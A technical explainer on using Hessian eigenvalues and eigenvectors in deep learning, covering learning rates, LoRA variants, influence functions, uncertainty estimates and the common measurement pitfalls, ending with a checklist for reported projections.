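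With a single learning rate of 1/λ₁, progress is slow along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. LeCun and colleagues also suggested using a rate of 1/λₖ along each of the first K − 1 eigenvectors and 1/λ_K in all other directions. With eigenvalues of 1000, 100 and 1 and K = 2, the rate along the flattest direction would rise from 0.001 to 0.01. They expected training to be 3 to 10 times faster with K = 5, but reported no experiment. Some later optimizers similarly scale the top and bulk parts of the update separately.

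The 1/λ₁ rule also treats sharpness as fixed, although sharpness changes with the learning rate. *Stepping on the Edge* (2024) found that classical learning-rate tuners can lower the loss more in a single step but eventually fall behind a constant rate in full-batch training. One reason is that cutting the rate when sharpness rises lets sharpness rise further.

For large models, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) replaces the largest eigenvalue with "critical sharpness". Once the direction of the optimizer's update is known, computing critical sharpness takes fewer than ten evaluations of the loss and no eigenvectors. This measure reproduced the rise in sharpness and the edge of stability in OLMo-2 language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

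### Why variants of LoRA need different learning rates

LoRA fine-tunes a language model by freezing each chosen weight matrix W and training two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. Standard LoRA starts with B = 0 and a random A. Lee and colleagues compared it with nine variants, tuning the learning rate for each. On mathematical problems with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, but their best learning rates differed widely.

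To explain the differences, the researchers computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the start of training for the A and B matrices attached to each query matrix. These are the results relative to standard LoRA:

| Variant | Starting values of B and A | Largest eigenvalue | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | Both random | About 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | Smallest singular components of W | About 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
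| PiSSA | Largest singular components of W | About 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA | Factors of W from a QR decomposition | Up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |
| LoRA-GA | Singular vectors of the gradient | Up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |

A scalar version of LoRA shows where the extra curvature can come from. If the output is (w + ba)x and the loss is squared error, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is (a² + b²)x². Standard LoRA starts with b = 0, so only a contributes. Variants that start with large values of both a and b have more curvature.

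Higher curvature goes with a lower best learning rate, but not in proportion. On Gemma-3-1B and Llama-2-7B, PiSSA's eigenvalues were again much higher than standard LoRA's, yet its best learning rate for mathematics was only 1.8 to 3.2 times lower. PiSSA also tolerated some high rates better, which it shouldn't have if initial sharpness determined when training fails. At a rate of 0.0011, it still scored 28% on mathematics with Llama-2-7B, while standard LoRA scored zero.

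The measurement covers one block of the Hessian at one moment and leaves out any preconditioner. It is still useful for choosing where to begin a search, and it takes little data or compute. Lee and colleagues needed only 500 examples and about ten minutes on one GPU for a layer.

### Plotting the loss

A loss plot shows how the loss changes as the parameters move along one or two chosen directions. The expected curvature along a random unit direction is the Hessian's trace divided by the number of parameters. If the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones, a plot along a random direction usually curves upward, even at a saddle point.

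*Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) shows that random two-dimensional plots can hide a saddle point, using an artificial loss function with 1,801 parameters. At its saddle point, 1,000 eigenvalues are 1, 800 are −1 and one is zero. The trace is 200, so the curvature along a random unit direction averages 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and almost all random directions curve upward. About 0.5% of 10,000 random plots showed a saddle. In another example, with 500 eigenvalues of each sign and a trace of zero, about 70% did.

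They then examined image classifiers that had fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Network | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Most negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | 5,007.9 | −16.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | 1,937.5 | −109.1 |

Both networks appeared to be at a minimum when the loss was plotted along random directions, but plots along the eigenvectors with the largest and most negative eigenvalues showed a saddle. The top eigenvector alone would not have revealed it, because the loss curves downward along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. For DenseNet-121, moving about 0.2 along that eigenvector reduced the training loss more than tenfold, but the test loss there was relatively high.

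Plots along these two eigenvectors show the extremes of the curvature and leave out the nearly flat directions that make up most of parameter space. Plots along random directions are more useful for estimating average curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler fit parabolas to the loss along many random lines to estimate the trace without Hessian-vector products. Their random directions have Gaussian entries and are not scaled to unit length, so the expected curvature along them is the trace rather than the trace divided by the number of parameters. For the neural networks, they also rescaled the random directions to match the size of the network's filters but left the eigenvectors unscaled, so the steepness of the two kinds of plot is not directly comparable.

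The top eigenvectors can also be used to measure how the loss surface changes when the training set grows. In *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026) add one training example and average the squared change in the loss over random points near the trained solution. For a transformer, sampling these points only from a small subspace spanned by top eigenvectors gave the same result as sampling them from the full parameter space, to within numerical noise.

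This agreement is weaker evidence for the top eigenvectors than it seems, because random directions might have agreed just as well. Near the solution, the change in the loss is a constant plus terms that depend on the displacement. If the displacements are small, the constant is much larger than those terms in any subspace.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were removed and the model trained again. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss over N examples. Let g′ be the gradient of the loss on the example to remove, and g the gradient of the loss on the prediction of interest. Removing the example shifts the minimum by a small displacement δ, at which the gradient of the remaining loss is zero. To first order, this means

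Hδ = g′/N

The loss on the prediction changes by approximately gᵀδ. Writing both gradients in the Hessian's eigenbasis gives

gᵀδ = (1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢ · g)(vᵢ · g′) / λᵢ

If both gradients have a component of 1 along each of three eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1000, 1 and 0.001, the terms in the sum are 0.001, 1 and 1000 respectively. The flattest direction, with eigenvalue 0.001, accounts for 99.9% of the total, and keeping only the top eigenvector would leave one millionth of it. An eigenvalue of zero would make the sum infinite.

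Damping, which replaces λᵢ with λᵢ + d, limits these terms. With d = 1, they become 0.001, 0.5 and 0.999. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) sets d in proportion to the largest absolute eigenvalue. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) instead drops every eigenvalue whose absolute value is below 0.0001. Such a cutoff also protects against rounding errors. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that an eigenvalue that should be zero can come out as a tiny number, and its inverse would then dominate the result.

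Real gradients tend to be larger along sharp directions, which offsets part of the division by λᵢ. If H is the Fisher matrix and labels come from the model's own predictions, the mean squared gradient component along vᵢ is exactly λᵢ. Each direction then contributes λᵢ/(λᵢ + d) to an example's average influence on itself, apart from the factor 1/N. For the invented spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 100,000 of 0.001, the totals are:

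| Damping d | Ten sharp directions | 100,000 flat directions | Share of the sharp directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 990 | 1% |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Flat directions can dominate together because there are so many of them, even when no single one is important. The choice of damping largely determines how much the top eigenvectors matter.

### Alternatives to keeping only the top eigenpairs

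Methods for large networks usually avoid individual Hessian eigenvectors. One option is to solve (G + dI)x = g by repeated Hessian-vector products, with the Gauss-Newton matrix G in place of H. A standard solver starts from x = 0 and repeats

x → x − s(G + dI)x + sg

The step size s must be below 1/(λ₁ + d), where d is the damping, and the sharpest directions converge first. With λ₁ = 1000, s = 0.0009 and negligible damping, the part of the solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 is 9% complete after 100 steps and 59% complete after 1,000. Stopping early therefore suppresses the flat directions, as extra damping would.

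*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver's convergence along the flat directions. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC, the layer-by-layer method used for editing weights, but re-estimates each eigenvalue from the mean squared gradient component along its eigenvector. EK-FAC alone gives a quick but biased answer. Using it as a preconditioner lets the solver reach a more accurate answer in hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

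The extra accuracy can greatly improve influence estimates. For a network with convolutional layers, the corrected solver raised the rank correlation between predicted influence and the results of actual retraining from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6, in both cases averaging over several trained models. Separating the solution into parts with different levels of curvature showed that the low-curvature parts were essential for good estimates.

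Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, do keep the directions with the highest curvature, but in order to save storage. A single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 GB at half precision, so storing one for every training example is impractical. Their method compresses each gradient, one layer at a time:

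1. Project the gradient onto the EK-FAC eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and divide each component by √(λᵢ + d).
2. Find the directions in which these rescaled gradients are largest on average, and keep only those components.
3. Store the sign of each remaining component as one bit, plus one number per layer for their average size.

The second step corrects for errors in the EK-FAC eigenvectors and accounts for the difference between the Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices.

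On GPT-2, this method predicted the results of retraining better than the other compression methods tested and used a sixteenth of their storage. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it used less than 16 KB per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage.

This is consistent with the finding that low-curvature parts are essential. Sixteen kilobytes can hold about 130,000 one-bit components, far more than the handful of outliers in an image classifier. Keeping only the top ten eigenvectors would discard much more. Damping has also already reduced the contribution of the directions that Heo and colleagues discard.

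### Uncertainty estimates

The Laplace approximation uses the same matrix to estimate how precisely the data determine the parameters. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values before training, and approximates the distribution after training by a Gaussian centered on the trained parameters. If the prior is Gaussian with precision τ (a variance of 1/τ) in every direction, and the loss is the average negative log-likelihood over N examples, then

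variance along vᵢ = 1 / (Nλᵢ + τ)

The factor N appears because the likelihood multiplies over examples, so the relevant loss is the sum and not the average. With 10,000 examples and τ = 1, three eigenvalues give:

| Curvature of the average loss | Variance before training | Variance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The data determine the parameters almost completely along the first eigenvector and provide no information about them along the last. The parameter values are therefore most certain along the top eigenvectors.

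Most of a prediction's uncertainty comes from directions other than the top eigenvector. If the prediction's gradient has a component of 1 along each of the three eigenvectors, the prediction's variance is about 1.09. Keeping only the top eigenvector and treating the other directions as exactly known would give 0.00001, which is far too small. Giving the other directions their prior variance instead yields 2, which is too large but much closer, and still requires only the top eigenvector and the length of the gradient.

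*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that, under this approximation, the damped influence-function formula gives exactly the covariance between the loss on a prediction and the loss on a training example, up to a sign convention. The damping corresponds to the prior precision, with d = τ/N.

The same paper calls the Laplace approximation invalid for neural networks and estimates the covariance without a Hessian. The approximation assumes that the loss is quadratic over the whole width of the distribution, but along a flat direction that width can be too large for the assumption to hold. An eigenvalue negative enough to make Nλᵢ + τ negative would also give a negative variance, though using G instead of H avoids this.

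### Quantization

Training with weights rounded to a few bits is slow, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the flat regions around saddle points that they found in their LLaMA-3 model. Their remedy, WinQ, periodically moves the unrounded weights part of the way toward their rounded values and adds random noise to the weights when computing gradients. It doesn't project anything onto eigenvectors.

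In the 2-bit model, moving the weights 40% of the way raised the largest absolute eigenvalue by 84% and reduced the share of near-zero eigenvalues by 21%. Together with the noise, the method made training 1.5 to 4 times faster at precisions below 4 bits.

Higher curvature could help training leave a saddle point. Under plain gradient descent, a small displacement along a direction of negative curvature grows at a rate proportional to |λ|, so an 84% larger |λ| would cut the escape time by almost half. But the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value may be positive, and a positive eigenvalue doesn't speed up the escape. The model was also trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent, and AdamW's dynamics depend on the preconditioned Hessian. Moving the weights toward their rounded values also reduces the rounding error, so the change in curvature may not have caused the speedup.

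## How measurements of spectra and projections go wrong

Rounding errors can make the Lanczos method find the same eigenvector twice. A small learning rate can make an unstable subspace look stable, and a commutator can give a random direction a better score than a nearly correct one. Other errors come from the choice of data, definitions and coordinates. Top eigenvectors computed from a few hundred examples can be largely specific to those examples, and a mini-batch gradient can be mostly noise. Rescaling a network's weights can also change how much of its gradient and weights lies along the top eigenvectors, without changing the network's outputs.

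### Extreme eigenvalues from too few examples

A Hessian computed from a batch of examples equals the full Hessian plus sampling error. This error averages to zero over many batches, but the largest eigenvalue is still too high on average. That eigenvalue is the maximum curvature over all directions, and the maximum tends to occur in a direction where the sampling error is positive. For example, if two batches have Hessians diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3), each has a largest eigenvalue of 3, but the largest eigenvalue of their average, diag(2, 2), is 2.

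Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, estimate the size of this effect with random-matrix theory. They assume that the full Hessian has few nonzero eigenvalues and that the errors in its entries are similar in size and only weakly dependent. The errors alone then have eigenvalues spread over a semicircle from −2s to 2s. For a batch that is a small part of the dataset,

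s = σ√(p/B)

where σ is the typical variation of one Hessian entry between examples. The batch Hessian therefore has a broad bulk even if the full Hessian's bulk is exactly zero. A true outlier λ appears at

λ + s²/λ if λ > s

and vanishes into the bulk otherwise. *Outlier eigenvalues and eigenvectors of generalized Wigner matrices with finite-rank perturbations* (2026) calls this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The eigenvectors undergo a matching transition, according to *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009). In this model, the squared cosine between the measured and true eigenvectors is 1 − s²/λ² above the threshold and zero below it.

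| True eigenvalue | Measured with s = 2 | Squared cosine | Measured with 16 times the data (s = 0.5) | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 0.96 | 10.03 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.56 | 3.08 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Hidden in a bulk that ends at 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

When s = 2, the measured value of a true eigenvalue of 3 is 44% too high, and 44% of the measured eigenvector's squared length lies in wrong directions. The two percentages are always equal in this model because both are s²/λ². In a section title of *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) summarizes the pattern, in which sharp directions of the true loss survive and others "wash out".

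Granziol and colleagues report that the theory describes VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 well, but its assumptions often fail. The Gauss-Newton matrix G of 100 images in ten classes has at most 900 nonzero eigenvalues, all positive, so its errors cannot form a symmetric semicircle across millions of dimensions. Granziol and colleagues derive a separate formula for G, which also predicts an increase in the largest eigenvalue. The long tail of a language model's spectrum doesn't fit the assumption of few nonzero eigenvalues either. The formulas therefore predict the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

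### Finding and measuring directions with the same batch

The error is larger when researchers treat a batch's eigenvalue as the full loss's curvature along that batch's eigenvector. In *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) computed the top 100 eigenvectors of G from 512 images for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. The curvature along these eigenvectors was about ten times as large on those 512 images as on the full training set. On other batches, it was close to the full-data value.

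The eigenvalues themselves were very similar from batch to batch, so the problem was not an unusually sharp batch. The eigenvectors were different. If u is an eigenvector from one batch, the curvature along it on another batch is

Σⱼ λⱼ (u · vⱼ)²

where λⱼ and vⱼ belong to the other batch. For example, if u has 10% of its squared length along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10 and the rest along flat directions, the curvature is only 1. Tatzel and colleagues describe this as regression to the mean: the most extreme directions for one batch are less extreme for the next. The bias was smaller with 2,048 images and larger in deeper and wider networks.

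Their remedy is to find the directions with one batch and measure the curvature along them with another. This corrects the curvatures but doesn't make the directions any more accurate. They tested it on the Laplace approximation for a CIFAR-10 network, using two half-size batches to keep the total computation about the same. The uncertainty estimates closely matched those from all 40,000 training images, while the single-batch estimates became erratic when the prior was weak.

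### How much data is enough

The amount of data needed depends on what is being measured. Lee and colleagues compared samples of 500 and 10,000 examples, drawing five random subsets of each size, and found that about 500 gave a stable estimate. They needed only the largest eigenvalue of one small adapter block, and ran the check on one LoRA variant in one layer. Meterez and colleagues needed far more data because they wanted the tail of a whole language model's spectrum. They compared 10 million with 100 million tokens for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix at the end of training, and found little difference.

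In the random-matrix model, measuring an isolated eigenvalue to a given relative accuracy takes a hundred times as much data if the eigenvalue is ten times smaller. The tail of a spectrum can be accurate even when individual eigenvalues are not, because the curve counts how many eigenvalues exceed each curvature.

Both checks compared only eigenvalues. If a well-separated outlier eigenvalue stays the same as the sample grows, that suggests its eigenvector is reliable too. In the tail, where eigenvalues are close together, the eigenvectors can still be almost arbitrary. Comparing several batches of the same size is a weaker check than growing the sample, because the batches share the same bias. Tatzel and colleagues' batches had nearly identical eigenvalues even though their eigenvectors matched poorly.

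### Mini-batch gradients

A mini-batch gradient is the full gradient g plus noise ε, so its squared length within a fixed top subspace is

‖g_top‖² + 2 g_top · ε_top + ‖ε_top‖²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. Let V be the total variance of the per-example noise and V_top the part of it in the top subspace. If the examples are independent draws, the expected squared lengths are

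‖g_top‖² + V_top/B for the top part

‖g‖² + V/B for the whole gradient

Suppose the full gradient has squared length 1 and a top share of 90%, and the per-example noise has total variance 10,000. The table shows the expected squared length of the top part divided by that of the whole gradient, for noise with two different top shares.

| Batch size | Noise variance in the batch gradient | Measured share if half the noise is in the top subspace | Measured share if 1% of it is |
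|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 70% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 90% | 89% |

At batch size 100, the noise has a hundred times the squared length of the full gradient, so the measured share is almost entirely that of the noise and barely reflects the full gradient's 90%. A low top share for mini-batch gradients and a high one for the full gradient can both be correct at the same point in training.

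Two independent batches can remove this bias as well. Because independent errors cancel on average, the dot product of the two gradients has expected value ‖g‖², and the dot product of their top parts has expected value ‖g_top‖². A single pair can give a very inaccurate or even negative result, so the method requires averaging both dot products over many pairs before taking their ratio.

These formulas assume that the gradient and the top subspace are computed from different data. If both come from the same batch, their noise is correlated. For a batch of one image in a ten-class problem with softmax and cross-entropy, G has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, and the image's gradient always lies in the span of their eigenvectors. The top share for k = 9 is therefore 100%, whatever the full gradient is. The effect is weaker in a larger batch, but the eigenvectors still tilt toward examples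 with large gradients, which also contribute most to the batch gradient.

Tatzel and colleagues measured a related bias in the conjugate gradient method, which minimizes a quadratic along successive search directions built from the batch's gradients. The batch loss sloped downward along every direction, but the loss on the full training set sloped upward along most of them.

### The choice of k and the baseline

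The share of a gradient's squared length that lies in the span of the top k eigenvectors can only rise as k grows, so a share of 40% for k = 100 does not show more concentration than 30% for k = 10. The choice of k matters most where neighboring eigenvalues are close. Suppose the tenth and eleventh eigenvalues are 5.01 and 4.99, and 40% of the gradient's squared length lies in the plane of their eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with such close eigenvalues rotate easily within their plane, so the tenth can contribute anything from 0 to 40 percentage points to the share for k = 10. Plotting the share against k would reveal this problem, and choosing a k at which the spectrum has a clear gap would avoid it.

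Some studies report a vector's cosines with individual eigenvectors instead of the top share. The squares of these cosines add up to the top share, so if a vector has a cosine of 0.5 with each of three top eigenvectors, the three together account for 75% of its squared length.

The chance level k/p is also easy to exceed, because it assumes a vector spread evenly over all parameters. In Meterez and colleagues' language model, the chance level for the top 8,192 eigenvectors is 0.005% across the whole model. At small and medium batch sizes, however, these eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer. If they lay entirely in that layer, a random vector confined to it would have an expected share of 0.1%, twenty times higher. Shuffling a gradient's entries within each layer would give a fairer baseline, because it preserves how much of the gradient each layer holds. A share well above this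 baseline could not be explained only by the gradient's concentration in certain layers.

### Training mode and evaluation mode

Dropout switches off a random set of units on every training pass. If it stays on during a Lanczos run, each Hessian-vector product uses a slightly different Hessian, but the method assumes the Hessian is fixed. Tatzel and colleagues removed the dropout layers from their network so that only the choice of data could vary.

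When a network uses batch normalization in training mode, the measured Hessian depends on how the examples are grouped into mini-batches, because each mini-batch is normalized with its own statistics. In evaluation mode, batch normalization uses fixed averages from training instead.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, compared training and evaluation mode on a WideResNet with 36.5 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100 with and without weight decay. The largest eigenvalue was almost 30 times higher with weight decay than without when measured in training mode, and nearly 1,000 times higher when measured in evaluation mode. The mode made much less difference for a VGG-16 trained with two different optimizers, where the ratio between the two largest eigenvalues was almost 40 in training mode and 35 in evaluation mode.

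Training mode is the natural choice for studying the stability of the optimizer's steps, because the optimizer uses the training-mode loss. Measurements in evaluation mode describe the finished model as it makes predictions. Results from two studies are comparable only if both used the same mode.

### Curvature hidden in ReLU kinks

A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Automatic differentiation therefore misses any curvature that comes from these jumps.

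Suppose the loss is the average of max(0, x − tᵢ) over 1,000 examples, with the kinks tᵢ evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Each kink changes the slope by only 0.001, and the loss closely follows the parabola x²/2, whose curvature is 1. But the second derivative between any two kinks is zero, so automatic differentiation returns zero. Dividing the difference between the slopes at x − 0.1 and x + 0.1 by 0.2 gives about 1. If the distance from x is 0.00001 instead of 0.1, the same calculation usually gives 0, but it gives 50 when a kink lies between the two points.

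With a million examples, the loss is even closer to the parabola, but its second derivative is still zero between kinks. Averaging over infinitely many inputs before differentiating does make the loss smooth. Arjevani and Field (2020) take this approach in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, for two-layer networks with d Gaussian inputs and k hidden units. At several families of minima, most of the dk eigenvalues are near zero, but some grow linearly with k, and the number of these is proportional to d.

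The Gauss-Newton matrix uses only first derivatives of the network's outputs, so the missing curvature affects only the remainder of the Hessian. It is unclear how large the missing curvature is in practical networks. Smooth activation functions, which many language models use, avoid the problem.

### Rescaling the weights

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the Hessian. The table shows two weight settings for a network with one hidden unit, f = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), and the loss ½(f − 1)² on one example with x = 1 and target 1. Both settings fit the example exactly.

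| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Share of the top eigenvector on w₂ | 50% | 99.99% |
| Top share of the weight vector | 100% | 0.04% |
| Stability limit on the learning rate | 1 | 0.02 |

A linear change of coordinates θ = Aφ turns H into AᵀHA, a rule that *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) applies to the Hessian's trace. If A multiplies every parameter by the same number d, all eigenvalues scale by a factor of d², but the eigenvectors and top shares stay the same. Scaling parameters by different amounts changes the eigenvectors too.

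*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses such rescalings to challenge the idea that flat minima generalize better. Rescaling can turn any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian into another with identical outputs and an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. A large top eigenvalue alone therefore cannot show that a network will perform badly on new data. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) found that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network changed the spectrum but not the connection between the top eigenvectors and the boundary between classes.

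Granziol objects that rescaling can also give the gradient an arbitrary size and direction, yet gradient descent works well in practice. Researchers normally keep the parameterization fixed, so comparing the sharpness of similarly trained networks might still be useful. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021), Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that rescaling could change a network's flatness arbitrarily, but further training quickly returned it to a typical value. They also point out that correcting for the size of each layer's weights isn't enough, because one can rescale individual neurons within a layer.

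Sharpness can mislead even without artificial rescaling. Granziol trained a softmax classifier on MNIST with three strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 |

The sharper solutions were more accurate. Without weight decay, the weights can grow larger and make the predictions more confident, which lowers the curvature under cross-entropy.

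Adam's preconditioner rescales the parameters. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1, a gradient component of 1 each, and Adam divisors of 1 and 0.0025. The preconditioned curvatures are 100 and 400, and the rescaled gradient components are 1 and 20. The top eigenvector's share of the squared gradient norm rises from 50% to 99.75%, and that eigenvector points along the second parameter instead of the first. The removable loss, gᵢ²/(2λᵢ), is still 0.005 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. In general, the total removable loss of a quadratic does not depend on the coordinates, although the way it divides among eigenvectors can.

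Preconditioning reduces but does not remove the effect of rescaling weights. In the network with one hidden unit, suppose each parameter's divisor is the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that parameter. Moving from weights (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) then raises the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian from 2 to 10.1. Without preconditioning, the same move raises the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01.

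### How long the local picture stays accurate

Eigenvectors and projections describe the loss near one point, and training may soon move too far from that point for them to be useful. Meterez and colleagues tested how long a frozen local model predicts the loss to within 10%, which gives a rough idea of how soon this happens. The table shows that time as a percentage of the whole training budget, first for the linearized network with the exact cross-entropy loss and then for the quadratic built from G. Each test covered 10% of the budget, so 10 is the maximum.

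| Checkpoint | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.5 / 1.0 | 3.5 / 1.9 | 7.7 / 4.8 |
| 90% | 10 / 9.0 | 10 / 8.4 | 10 / 10 |
| 100% | 10 / 10 | 9.4 / 9.4 | 10 / 5.8 |

Early in training, the quadratic approximation failed almost at once. At batch size 1,024, 0.3% of the budget is about nine steps. Near the end of training, the quadratic usually stayed accurate for most of the test. At the halfway point, the linearized network stayed accurate longer than the quadratic at all three batch sizes.

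These runs used a cosine learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate and averaged weights, the approximations followed the real training run very poorly, and Meterez and colleagues suspect the edge of stability is the cause. The good late results may therefore depend on the falling learning rate. The test also compares only the loss, so errors along different eigenvectors could cancel out. It also uses G, which leaves out all negative curvature.

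### A checklist for reported projections

1. **Vector:** Is it the full gradient, a mini-batch gradient, the optimizer's update or the weights? For a mini-batch gradient, look for the batch size and the amount of noise.
2. **Matrix:** Do the eigenvectors belong to H, G or the preconditioned Hessian, and do they cover the whole network or one layer?
3. **Data:** How many examples produced the eigenvectors, do the results hold with more, and did the gradient come from different examples?
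4. **Share:** Is the number squared, what is k, and is there a gap in the spectrum at that point?
5. **Baseline:** How large is the share for a random vector with the same distribution over layers?
6. **Settings:** Were dropout and batch normalization in training or evaluation mode, and are the activations smooth?
7. **Timing:** When in training did the measurement take place, and how many steps later does the claim apply?
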